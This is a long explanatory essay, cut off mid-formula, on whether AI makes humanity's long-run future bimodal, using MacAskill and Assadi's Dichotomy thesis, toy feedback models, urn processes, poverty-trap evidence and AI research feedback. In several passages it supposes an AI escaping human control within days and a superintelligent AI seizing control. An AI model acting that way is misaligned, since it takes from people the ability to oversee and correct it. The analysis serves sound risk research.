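# Will AI push the long-run future towards extremes? Bimodal and gradual views, and the problem of near misses

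## What it means for the future to be bimodal

Some writers expect humanity's long-run future to be either close to the best we could feasibly reach or worth almost nothing, with little chance of anything in between. This view is called bimodal, after the statistical term for a distribution with two separate peaks. Others expect the likely futures to range continuously from terrible to excellent. Much of the dispute goes back to a 2013 reply by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to fellow philosopher Nick Beckstead. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the futures we are likely to get "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad, and less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in how well they go.

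An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential. Humanity could survive such a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value and preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas. It is less settled how big a loss has to be to count as drastic. Greaves (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that the point is not completely clear and that terminology varies.

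Many people expect AI to determine which of Bostrom's two categories the future falls into. The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* describes, and rejects, a simplified story common among "rationalists", the community around the internet forum LessWrong. In this story, someone builds an incredibly powerful AI fairly soon. If researchers have by then solved the alignment problem (roughly, how to make such a system pursue the aims people want it to) and applied the solution, the result is something like utopia, and otherwise everyone dies.

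### The definition of Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi turned Bostrom's remark into a precise thesis, which they call Dichotomy and argue against. Dichotomy is the claim that, across possible futures, the distribution of "the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of ..." is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". On this view, a significant amount of probability lies in a region of low or near-zero value, another significant amount lies in a region of high value, and there is little in between.

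This definition counts only the difference that human-originating civilisation makes, so a universe full of flourishing aliens does not raise the score of a civilisation that had nothing to do with them. "Human-originating" also includes any AI successors, so a future without people could in principle fall in either cluster.

The last clause, about actions, makes the thesis much stronger than a forecast. Someone might expect the future to reach one of two extremes on its current path, but think that a determined effort could bring about something in the middle. That person has a bimodal forecast but rejects Dichotomy, because Dichotomy rules out any action that moves outcomes outside the two clusters. Under Dichotomy, people can still change how likely each cluster is, which is why the thesis matters to those who want to concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe.

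Only one future will happen. The peaks are in a probability distribution, which describes what someone should expect given what they know, so new knowledge can remove a peak even if nothing in the world has changed. For example, someone who learned for certain that the alignment problem had an easy solution might drop the lower peak.

### Three claims that come apart

People who call the future bimodal often also have divergence or steepness in mind, but any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. Divergence means that some process drives outcomes apart, so that small early differences grow into large late ones. Steepness means that value falls sharply just short of the target, so that an almost-right future is worth little. People readily add both claims when they think about AI, because they can easily picture a system that keeps improving itself and a small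 error in its aims that spoils everything.

A forecast can have two peaks even if no process amplifies small differences and no near miss is ruinous. Suppose a world has to adopt one of two permanent constitutions and draws lots between them. The future reaches about 80% of the best feasible value under one and about 20% under the other. Small flaws in the drafting of either lower that value by only a percentage point or two. The forecast therefore has two clear peaks, near 80% and 20%.

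Compound interest can make outcomes diverge without making them bimodal. If ten thousand people deposit the same sum for a hundred years, at rates that follow a bell curve around 3%, a saver on 2% ends up with about 7 times the deposit, a saver on 3% with about 19 times and a saver on 4% with about 51 times. The final fortunes still form one hump with a long upper tail, because most savers had rates near 3% and no dividing point split them into two groups. If each pound does the same amount of good, there is no steep fall in value either.

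*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a toy model of steepness alone. The value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With five factors, a future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and one that beats three quarters of the rest is worth about 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth about 0.48 or more. The distribution has a single peak, at zero, and nothing in the model drives outcomes apart over time, because each factor takes its value once and keeps it.

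A small target can still be hit often if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal make a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Steep value gives one peak at the bottom if no one aims at the target, but could give one peak at the top if people aim at it skilfully. Getting two peaks from steepness requires a further premise about aim, for example that a civilisation either pursues the right target wholeheartedly or hardly at all.

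### Route and destination

How quickly AI changes the world is a separate question from how extreme the long-run outcome will be. Slow change in many small steps could lead to a bimodal future or to a graded one, where the likely end values form a continuous range, and so could a sudden break. Writers sometimes confuse the two questions, either by presenting slow change as a reason to doubt extreme outcomes or by taking extreme outcomes for granted because they expect a sudden break.

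| | Graded outcomes | Two-peaked outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual path** | Over centuries, groups with different values bargain over resources, and the share that goes to good uses settles anywhere between none and all. | Over decades, people hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, and in the end they either keep the final say or lose it for good. |
| **Sudden path** | A dictator seizes permanent power within days, and the value of the future then depends on what that one person happens to want. | An AI system escapes human control within days, and it either pursues good aims in full or wipes humanity out. |

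MacAskill and Assadi use the example of a dictator to make Dichotomy look doubtful from the start. A dictator whom nobody can remove might want to maximise the good, maximise the bad, or do anything in between, and the world would turn out accordingly. The takeover is as abrupt as in any of the AI scenarios, but the possible outcomes still form a continuum.

People more often overlook the slow handover of decisions to AI. No single step looks momentous, and at each step people could in principle turn back. Whether they do depends on whether they notice the drift and still have the power to reverse it. A slow handover gives them valuable time to correct course, but it does not by itself make an outcome between the extremes achievable.

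Either kind of route ends in lock-in, which happens when a civilisation enters, or starts to slide towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Lock-in can occur at any level of value, so a permanent arrangement that achieves half of what was possible counts, as does a permanent tyranny.

### How to put a number on a future

Saying that a future is worth 10% or 90% of the best requires a scale of value. Using population, wealth or years of happy life as the scale would assume a contested moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this by defining value in terms of gambles. They assign 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity, and 1 to the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over how things could go, so reaching it would take exceptional luck, but it need not be the best that physics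 allows.

Any other future then gets its number from a comparison. Suppose that a guarantee of some future is exactly as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. That future is worth 0.5. If the guarantee is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, it is worth 0.1. In general:

value of F = p, where a guarantee of F is exactly as good as probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction.

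The same method gives negative values to futures worse than extinction. If a 50–50 gamble between a terrible future and the best feasible one is as good as certain extinction, the terrible future is worth −1, because half of 1 plus half of −1 is 0, the value of extinction. On this scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it is worth at least 0.9 and mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5.

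The numbers depend on a moral view that can rank every pair of gambles and whose rankings satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms is transitivity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Many views meet both conditions, including some on which the right act is not always the one with the best results. A view on which some futures are incomparable fails the first condition, and on such a view there may be no answer to how many peaks the distribution has.

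The standard test case is to ask how valuable a world called common-sense utopia would be. In this world, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they can live on Earth or beyond it as they choose. They may do almost anything that does not harm others. They settle conflicts by bargaining rather than war, and science advances safely. Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

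Common-sense utopia seems intuitively to rank high on the scale. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. That puts common-sense utopia above 0.001, and most people would probably turn down far better odds. But if common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, then a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is the better option, because its expected value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Many readers will find that gamble appalling, which is some evidence that they place common-sense utopia in the upper half of the scale.

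If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation puts to good use, however, a paradise around one star achieves only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia, confined to the solar system, would achieve far less still. The same world can therefore belong to the upper peak on one moral view and the lower peak on another, even if people agree about what will happen in it.

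Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that futures which lose out to the 60–40 gamble might still be wonderful in absolute terms. A world far better than today's, without war or poverty and full of joy and discovery, could score only 0.00001 because so much more was possible. Bostrom spoke of very good and very bad scenarios, whereas the lower cluster in Dichotomy consists of futures that achieve little of what they could have. Someone could therefore accept Dichotomy, think the lower cluster far more likely, and still expect their descendants to have wonderful lives.

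### Why the number of peaks depends on the axis

Suppose a forecaster considers only four possible futures, worth 0.001%, 0.1%, 1% and 99% of the best feasible one, and gives them probabilities of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, this forecast looks strongly bimodal. The first three futures fall within the first hundredth of the axis, too close together to tell apart, and form a single peak with 85% of the probability. The other 15% is at the right edge.

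The same four futures can also be plotted on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same distance. If the axis runs from 0.001% to 100%, the stretch from 0.001% to 1% fills three fifths of it, compared with less than a hundredth of the linear axis. The two likelier futures are now near the middle, with a less likely one well out on either side, and a smooth curve through them has one broad hump, centred between 0.1% and 1%. The curve changes shape even though the forecaster's probabilities stay the same, because a peak is a place where much probability falls within a short stretch of the axis, and changing the axis stretches some regions and squeezes others.

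Which picture to use depends on the question. Because the scale of value comes from gambles, equal distances on the linear axis are equally important to anyone who maximises expected value. A move from 0.001% to 1% multiplies the value of the future by a thousand, but it adds only 0.999 percentage points, so it counts for slightly less than a move from 98% to 99%. Dichotomy is also a claim about the linear axis, because the practical conclusions MacAskill and Assadi draw from it assume that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the distance between the clusters. The logarithmic picture is better for seeing what kinds of world the forecaster has in mind. A thousandfold difference in value could be the difference between a small community of survivors and a flourishing civilisation, which are indistinguishable on the linear axis.

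A true logarithmic axis cannot show extinction, which has a value of 0, or anything worse. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* instead uses a pseudo-logarithmic axis, which compresses large values in both directions but passes through zero. It defines the total value of the future as the sum of the world's value at each moment until extinction, and sketches several distributions of that total. In one, the possible good futures differ enormously in how good they are. In another, very bad futures have a substantial probability. Another gives large probabilities to early extinction and to a moderately good future, while astronomically good and astronomically bad futures are close to impossible. This last distribution has two peaks even on the compressed axis, so changing the scale removes the two-peaked shape only when the low peak is really a wide spread of very different worlds.

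### From one peak to two by degrees

Bimodality itself comes in degrees, and a family of curves called beta distributions makes this easy to see. Let x be the value of the future as a share of the best, between 0 and 1, and let the probability density at x be proportional to

[x(1 − x)]^(a − 1).

Every curve in the family is symmetric with a mean of 0.5, and a single number, a, sets its shape. When a is above 1, the density is highest in the middle. When a equals 1, the exponent is zero and the density is the same everywhere. When a is below 1, the exponent is negative and the density rises towards both ends. As a shrinks towards 0, the distribution approaches a coin toss between a worthless future and the best one.

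| a | Shape | Probability that the future lies within 0.1 of either end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One hump in the middle | 0.2% |
| 2 | One broad hump | 6% |
| 1 | Flat | 20% |
| 0.5 | Shallow U | 41% |
| 0.1 | Steep U | 81% |
| 0.01 | Nearly binary | 98% |

At a = 0.5 the curve peaks at the two ends, but the future is still more likely than not to land between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone with that forecast could truthfully call it bimodal, though it is far from Dichotomy, which requires a very strong separation and so needs a to be around 0.1 or lower. People who disagree about whether the future "is bimodal" may therefore be disagreeing about where on this list it falls, and two people on either side of the flat line at a = 1 may disagree very little.

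The family is only an illustration. It leaves out futures worse than extinction, treats the two ends as equally likely, and can only have peaks at the ends or in the exact middle. But it does show that a distribution's shape can't be inferred from its average, since all six rows of the table have the same mean.

The published estimates of the value of the future are mostly averages of this kind. In Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives illustrative figures close to his own views. In these figures, humanity has a chance above 80% of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and if it does, the expected value of the future is less than 10% of the best feasible future. An expected value of 10% would fit a forecast in which every surviving future achieves about a tenth of what was possible, but it would fit equally well if one surviving future in ten were worth 91% of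 the best and the other nine were worth 1% each.

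## When feedback loops produce two outcomes and when they produce one

An average does not show how many peaks a forecast has, so the case for two peaks must be based on the process that produces the outcomes. People usually have reinforcing feedback in mind, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, interest on savings earns more interest, and an AI system that speeds up AI research could help people build a faster successor. Correcting feedback moves a system back towards some state after it departs from it, as when a shortage raises prices and the higher prices attract new suppliers.

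Four small models are enough to check whether compounding returns make outcomes extreme. They leave out almost everything about the real world, but we can use them to see which feature produces the second peak in the distribution of outcomes.

### Compound growth of one quantity

The savers in the earlier example each kept one interest rate for a century. Now let a single quantity V, such as a civilisation's wealth, grow at a rate that varies at random from year to year. Each year's percentage gain or loss applies to everything accumulated so far, so the effects multiply. Taking (natural) logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

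log V(T) = log V(0) + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T,

where g₁ is the growth in the log of V in the first year, and so on. If the yearly figures are independent, with mean m and standard deviation s, their sum is close to a normal distribution with mean mT and variance s²T. V itself then has what statisticians call a lognormal distribution. As multiples of the starting amount, its main landmarks are:

- most likely value (the peak): e^((m − s²)T)
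- median: e^(mT)
- mean: e^((m + s²/2)T)

If m = 0.02 and s = 0.1, a typical year leaves V about 10% above or below its trend. After 100 years the peak is at 2.7 times the starting amount, the median at 7.4 times and the mean at 12.2 times. About 31% of histories end above the mean. After 400 years the peak is at 55 times the starting amount, the median near 3,000 times and the mean near 22,000 times, and only 16% of histories end above the mean.

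So compounding produces very large differences between lucky and unlucky histories. But the formula for the peak gives only one value for any T, so the distribution never splits in two. On a logarithmic axis, it remains a bell curve that gets wider.

### Two rivals that divide a fixed total

Things change when two quantities grow in this way and the outcome depends on their relative size. Suppose that group A would put resources to good use, that group B would waste them, and that the two divide everything there is in proportion to their strength. The value of the future is then A's share, x = A/(A + B). If y = log(A/B), the share is

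x = 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

Log A and log B each follow a normal distribution, so their difference y does too. Let the groups start equal and have the same average growth, so that y has mean 0, and call its variance v. The share x then follows a logit-normal distribution, which has the density

f(x) = constant × e^(−y²/2v) / [x(1 − x)].

The numerator is largest at an even split, but the fraction 1/[x(1 − x)] is largest near the ends, because a wide range of ratios of A to B corresponds to a narrow range of shares there. For example, A's share is 99% at a ratio of 99:1 and 99.9% at 999:1.

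To find the peaks, take the logarithm of f, differentiate it with respect to y and set the result to zero. This gives 2x − 1 = y/v. Since 2x − 1 equals tanh(y/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, the condition becomes

tanh(y/2) = y/v.

An even split, y = 0, always satisfies this. The left side has a slope of 1/2 at the origin and then flattens, while the right side is a straight line with a slope of 1/v. If v is 2 or less, the line is at least as steep as the curve at the origin, so the two never meet again and the even split is the only peak. If v is above 2, the line is less steep than the curve at the origin and meets it again once on each side, so the even split becomes a trough between two peaks. *Unit-log-symmetric models* (2022), a statistics paper, gives a theorem with the same dividing point, stated as a standard deviation of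 √2.

How long this takes depends on the size of the yearly shocks. If each group has independent shocks with standard deviation s, then after T years log A and log B each have variance s²T, and their difference has variance v = 2s²T. The variance v passes 2 after 1/s² years, which is 100 years for s = 0.1 and about 11 years for s = 0.3.

| Years if s = 0.1 | Years if s = 0.3 | v | Position of the peaks | Probability that A's share is within 0.1 of either end |
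|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 100 | 11 | 2 | 50%, about to split | 12% |
| 125 | 14 | 2.5 | 14% and 86% | 16% |
| 200 | 22 | 4 | 2% and 98% | 27% |
| 400 | 44 | 8 | Almost at the ends | 44% |
| 4,200 | 460 | 84 | Almost at the ends | 81% |

The split is faint when it first appears. At v = 2.5, the two peaks are only about 7% higher than the trough between them. The last row has as much probability near the ends as the beta curve with a = 0.1, which was roughly where Dichotomy began. Reaching that point takes over forty times as long as forming a second peak.

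This model contains no reinforcing feedback between the rivals, because the group in front has no better prospects of growth, in percentage terms, than the group behind. The second peak comes from chance and from measuring the outcome as a share. *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models* warns ecologists about the same effect. They choose a very wide bell curve on the scale of y because they want to assume as little as possible, but this becomes a strong assumption about the probabilities, since extreme values of y become probabilities close to 0 or 1. The peaks are still real for anyone who cares about A's share on the linear axis, but they aren't evidence that being ahead helps a group grow faster.

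They also don't show that the winner's lead is permanent. Because y is as likely to rise as to fall, the group that is ahead in year 200 is behind in year 400 in one case out of four. A lasting difference in average growth matters more. If A grows one percentage point a year faster than B on average and s = 0.1, the chance that B is ahead after 2,000 years is below 0.1%, and nearly all the probability is at A's end.

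### A threshold between two destinations

Many people who expect extreme outcomes have a different picture in mind, in which a society above some critical level tends to improve and one below it tends to decay. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare this with a planet's gravity, which captures an object that comes close enough and lets others escape. All the starting points that lead to the same end state make up its basin of attraction, and the threshold is the border between two basins. A simple equation with this property is

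dx/dt = r · x(1 − x)(x − a).

Here x is how well things are going, from 0 to 1, a is the threshold, and r sets the speed. The factor (x − a) is positive above the threshold and negative below it, so x moves away from a on both sides. The factor x(1 − x) slows the movement to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. With a = 0.5 and r = 0.1 per year, two worlds that start slightly above and slightly below the threshold develop as follows.

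| Year | World that starts at 0.49 | World that starts at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 40 | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| 80 | 0.427 | 0.573 |
| 120 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 160 | 0.131 | 0.869 |
| 200 | 0.026 | 0.974 |

At first each world moves by about a fortieth of a percentage point a year. Its distance from the threshold grows by 2.5% a year and takes 28 years to double, so for decades an observer with a rough measure of x could not tell which world they were in. Later, each world moves away from the threshold by up to about half a percentage point a year. People who live through the first half-century might reasonably report that change is gradual and nothing decisive has happened, even though the equation already determines where they will end up.

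Even with this equation, a forecast has two peaks only if the forecaster is unsure which side of the threshold the world is on, because each starting point leads to one definite end. A forecaster who is sure that x starts between 0.6 and 0.8 should expect a single peak near 1, while one who spreads their belief evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 should expect two equal peaks. The argument for two peaks therefore depends on where we stand in relation to the threshold and how well we know that, as well as on whether a threshold exists.

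Real societies also suffer shocks. Add a random push to x each year, with standard deviation σ, and let the limits at 0 and 1 stop any push that would go beyond them. To cross from the upper end to the lower one, x now needs a run of bad luck that takes it down to 0.5 against the feedback. Adding up the opposing push along that route means integrating r · x(1 − x)(x − 0.5) from 0.5 to 1, which gives r/64. The standard theory of random motion over a barrier then implies that the average crossing time grows roughly in proportion to

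e^(r/(32σ²)).

Because σ is squared and sits inside an exponential, small changes in the size of the shocks make a vast difference. For r = 0.1, the average times to get from one end to the other are:

| Typical yearly shock | Average time to cross |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3.5 quadrillion years |
| 2 percentage points | 260,000 years |
| 3 percentage points | 3,900 years |
| 5 percentage points | 480 years |

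Whether a bad state is permanent can therefore depend on something nobody could measure well, such as whether shocks typically move a society by one point a year or by three. These figures also assume that shocks follow a bell curve, which makes big jumps extremely rare, but wars, revolutions and plagues can cause big jumps. If an event large enough to carry a society over the threshold happens once in a thousand years on average, the average wait to leave the bad state is at most about a thousand years, however small the ordinary shocks are.

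### Pólya's urn and competing technologies

In the threshold equation, the modeller has to choose the dividing point. Urn models show how one can emerge from a simple rule about which side gains next. The original urn model, which Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya published in 1923, starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The colour that is ahead is more likely to gain, so this is a simple form of reinforcing feedback.

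One might expect the urn to end up nearly all red or nearly all black. In fact every final share is equally likely. The first steps show why. After two draws the urn holds four balls. The chance that both draws were red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the chance that both were black is also 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the chance of one of each. The same evenness holds after any number of draws. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the general result: if the urn starts with a red balls and b black ones, the share of red settles at a random value whose density is proportional to

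x^(a − 1) (1 − x)^(b − 1).

When a = b, this is the beta family from the previous section, which is flat at a = 1, so the urn provides a mechanism for those curves. Adding c balls per draw to an urn that starts with one of each colour has the same effect as adding one ball per draw to an urn that starts with 1/c of each, so a = 1/c. Two balls per draw therefore give the shallow U, ten give the steep one and a hundred give the nearly binary curve. But if the urn starts with five balls of each colour and gains one per draw, the final shares form a hump in the middle. The feedback rule is the same in every case, but the shape depends on how large the early gains are relative to the number of balls at the start.

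In all these versions the share settles down because the urn keeps growing while the additions stay the same size, so each new ball changes the share less. Pemantle also reports that if every draw instead adds 10% of whatever the urn already holds, the share goes to 0 or 1 with certainty, even though the chance of drawing each colour is still proportional to its share. As with the two rivals, luck never averages out because the random changes grow in proportion to the total.

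**More than proportional reinforcement.** Another way to change the rule is to make the chance of drawing red proportional to R^α, where R is the number of red balls. When α = 1, this is Pólya's urn. When α is below 1, the colours' shares tend towards equality. When α is above 1, one colour eventually gets every new ball, which *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) calls monopoly.

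Pemantle describes a proof by the mathematician Herman Rubin in which each colour gains balls on its own clock. When a colour has k balls, the waiting time for its next one averages 1/k^α. If α is above 1, the waiting times add up to a finite total, so each colour would gain infinitely many balls in a finite time if left alone. The colour that does so first takes every draw from some point on, and the other gets only a finite number. If α is 1 or less, the total is infinite and neither colour can gain infinitely many balls in a finite time, so both keep gaining.

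With α = 2 and one ball of each colour, the first draw makes the count 2 to 1. The leading colour then has a 4/5 chance of winning the next draw, a 9/10 chance of winning the one after that if it wins that draw, and so on. Multiplying these chances together gives a 54% chance that the colour that wins the first draw wins every draw.

Monopoly can take much longer to emerge when the reinforcement is only slightly more than proportional. Near an even split, a small lead, measured as a share of the urn, grows in proportion to the urn's size raised to the power α − 1. With α = 1.1, the urn must grow about a thousandfold before the lead doubles. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* notes that in earlier simulations a clear leader also took a long time to emerge.

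Urns and thresholds turn out to be closely related. In a variant that Pemantle discusses, someone draws three balls at a time and adds one ball of the majority colour. When the share of red is x, the chance that red has the majority is x³ + 3x²(1 − x). Subtracting x gives the direction in which the share tends to move:

x³ + 3x²(1 − x) − x = 2x(1 − x)(x − 0.5).

This is the threshold equation with a = 0.5 and r = 2, except that time is now measured by the logarithm of the number of balls. The threshold arises because the larger side wins a majority vote with a probability greater than its share of the balls, not because the rule specifies a threshold.

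In Bernard Friedman's urn, from 1949, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. The balls of the other colour counteract any lead, so the share of red always converges to exactly one half. Pemantle remarks that this surprises many people, since it is true even if every draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and just one of the other.

That theorem gives the 1,000-to-1 urn a single outcome, but only in the limit of infinitely many draws. Over any period that could matter to anyone, the urn has two outcomes. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw leaves the winning colour with 99.8% of the balls. The gap between that colour's share and one half then shrinks so slowly that halving it would require the urn to grow by a factor of about 10^150, to far more balls than there are atoms in the observable universe.

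The economist W. Brian Arthur used a related model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) to study why one technology drives out another. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one by one in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve as more people adopt them. Early on, buyers follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B is equally likely to grow or shrink with each purchase. Once one technology is far enough ahead, its extra quality outweighs the tastes of those who would have preferred the other, so every later buyer chooses the leader and the market is locked in.

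If each kind of buyer switches when the other technology is 10 adoptions ahead, lock-in takes 100 purchases on average. If they switch only when it is 100 ahead, lock-in takes 10,000. Buyers' tastes also affect which technology is likely to win. If B's supporters switch when B is 10 behind, and A's supporters switch only when A is 30 behind, A wins three times out of four. The winner need not be the technology that would have been better in the long run. Arthur suggests that petrol engines may have beaten steam because one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead in the late 1890s.

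When returns diminish with adoption, the same buyers in the same random order produce a single outcome. A technology that gets too far ahead becomes less attractive, so buyers switch to the other one and the market settles at an even split. Arthur also notes an intermediate case, in which both technologies improve at first but then stop improving, at different levels, and can share the market. A feedback loop that compounds today might therefore stop before it determines the outcome.

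Arthur's model is also relevant to the clause about actions in Dichotomy. He considers a government that tries to balance two increasing-returns technologies by subsidising the one that has fallen behind. A small subsidy does nothing, and a large one drives out the former leader. In a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

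### What two lasting peaks require

Feedback loops produce two outcomes only if reinforcement is stronger than correction, and even weak correction can prevent the split if it has long enough to work. Suppose the weaker of the two rivals catches up slightly, perhaps by copying the leader or through taxes, so that a fraction k of the gap y = log(A/B) closes every year. The variance of y then levels off near s²/k instead of growing forever, and it passes 2, the threshold for two peaks, only if k is below about s²/2. With s = 0.1, closing 0.5% of the gap a year is enough to keep a single peak permanently. At that rate a gap takes about 140 years to halve, so few people would notice it closing. With s = 0.3, the necessary correction is about 5% a year.

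A reinforcing loop is therefore weak evidence for two peaks, because there may also be a correcting loop that is harder to see. Whether there are two peaks depends on the net effect, for example whether progress in AI speeds up further research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

Two peaks also require a limit at each end, where outcomes can pile up. The single growing quantity had no second peak because nothing stopped its upper tail from spreading. Suppose that, in the 100-year example, wealth beyond 12.2 times the starting amount is of no use to anyone. All the histories that would have gone further now count as 12.2. The same growth process then gives a forecast with two peaks, a new one exactly at that ceiling, with 31% of the probability, and the old one at about a fifth of the ceiling.

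The value of the future can't exceed that of the best feasible future, but this limit only produces a peak if many possible futures come close to it. Whether they do depends on the moral view, as it did for common-sense utopia. Futures that achieve nothing cluster at 0, but futures worse than extinction can add a tail below it.

For the future as a whole to have two likely outcomes, something must also prevent societies from later crossing from one end to the other. In the threshold model with shocks of five points a year, a forecast for any date in the distant future has two peaks, but a society crosses about every 480 years. Over a million years, nearly every such society would spend between about 48% and 52% of its time in the upper half. If value adds up over time, a forecast of the whole future's value would therefore have a single narrow peak in the middle.

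Crossings of the 0.5 threshold can stop in three ways. The total can grow until new events are too small to matter, as in Pólya's urn. One side can also become entrenched, so that fewer surprises reach it. Suppose shocks are still five points at the threshold but shrink in proportion to x(1 − x) towards the ends. A society that has reached x = 0.9 then has only about a 1% chance of ever falling back to 0.5. Finally, somebody may deliberately prevent a return, for instance with a constitution that AI systems enforce indefinitely.

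The long-run future has two likely outcomes only if both are permanent. Extinction is permanent, but a flourishing civilisation can still die out. With a constant extinction risk of 1% a century, 37% of flourishing civilisations would survive for 10,000 years and about one in 23,000 would survive for 100,000. If good futures need far longer than that to achieve most of their value, nearly all civilisations in the upper peak will end up in the lower one unless the risk falls towards zero.

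## Evidence on compounding advantages among households, countries and AI developers

Economists have looked hardest for real thresholds among the very poor. On one view, a household below some level of wealth stays poor because it is poor, but the same household would grow richer if it started above that level. This poverty trap has the same structure as the threshold equation. On the rival view, people stay poor because of differences in ability, talent or motivation. Each household then tends towards one level of wealth wherever it starts, so the effect of a gift wears off.

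### A poverty threshold in rural Bangladesh

Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why do people stay poor?*, tested these views with a large randomised transfer of cows in rural Bangladesh. The data cover 6,000 households, all extremely poor at the start, over 11 years. The families who received a transfer got much the same thing but already owned slightly different amounts, so their wealth differed afterwards. The researchers could then see whether each family became richer or poorer.

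The two views predict opposite changes in assets after the transfer. If each household tends towards a single level of assets, a household lifted well above its usual level should lose assets, and one still below that level should gain them. If there is a threshold, households above it should keep gaining and those below it should lose what they gained. Balboni and colleagues found the second pattern, with a threshold at roughly 9,300 taka of productive assets, or about 500 US dollars at local purchasing power. Households above it built up more assets, moved from casual farm labour or domestic service into running small livestock businesses, and grew out of poverty, while the reverse happened to households below it.

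The lottery decided who got a transfer but not what each family already owned, so families just above the threshold may have differed in other ways from those just below it. But another result counts against talent as the main explanation. Using a model of how people choose their work, Balboni and colleagues estimated that almost all the recipients had started in the wrong occupation for them, and that the gains from correcting this would be far larger than the cost of the programme.

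So a reinforcing process split similar families into two groups. But families in the lower group could escape it with one sufficiently large transfer, such as a cow. A small transfer would have been wasted, much like the small subsidy in Arthur's model of competing technologies. The two outcomes were also close together by the standards of this debate, since the better one was a small livestock business. Ghatak and Heil, who co-wrote the study, say several questions remain about how far the results apply to other settings, such as cities. A whole civilisation is an especially different setting, because it has no outside donor to provide such a transfer.

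### Twin peaks in world incomes

National incomes once seemed to follow a similar pattern. In *Twin Peaks* (1996), the economist Danny Quah studied incomes per person relative to the world average, using data from the 1960s to the 1980s. He estimated how likely countries at each income level were to move up or down, and worked out what the distribution would look like if those chances stayed the same. The projected distribution had one cluster of poor countries and another of rich ones, with few in between.

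A made-up example shows how much the long-run distribution depends on the chances of moving between classes staying the same. Suppose countries are poor, middling or rich. Each decade, 10% of poor countries move up to the middle and 10% of rich ones move down to it, while 20% of middling ones move up and 20% move down. In the long run, 40% of countries are poor, 20% are middling and 40% are rich. These two peaks persist even though no country is trapped, since a poor one leaves its class after a century on average. If 20% of poor countries instead moved up each decade and only 10% of middling ones fell back, with the other rates unchanged, the long-run shares would be 14% poor, 29% middling and 57% rich, and the lower peak would disappear.

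Real countries seem to have gone through a change of this kind. In *Converging to Convergence* (2021), Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You tested the early studies' findings against data from the decades that followed. They found a trend towards convergence from about 1990, with poorer countries growing faster on average than richer ones from about 2000. Growth had sped up among countries catching up and slowed at the frontier. Policies, institutions and education had also become more alike across countries.

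Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina disputed this reading in a published comment. They argued that lasting differences between countries distort such comparisons, and that the apparent change is much weaker once the analysis accounts for these differences. If they are right, each country may be approaching its own level of income rather than a common one.

Either way, two peaks that had lasted for decades weren't evidence of lock-in. Quah's forecast summarised how countries moved during one period and couldn't show whether that pattern would continue. But twenty years of convergence doesn't prove that the gap will close, and early leads have been very durable. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. If Mali's income per person grew one percentage point a year faster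 than Britain's, it would take about 320 years to catch up. If a new technology transformed the leading economies within a decade, such slow catch-up growth would have little time to narrow the gap.

### When software improves its own researchers

An AI developer has a compounding advantage if its AI systems help it build better ones. How far this goes depends largely on a number called r. Let S be the quality of the developer's software, measured so that doubling S lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let X be all the research effort spent on that software so far. Then r is the number of times S doubles when X doubles once:

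S = k · X^r,

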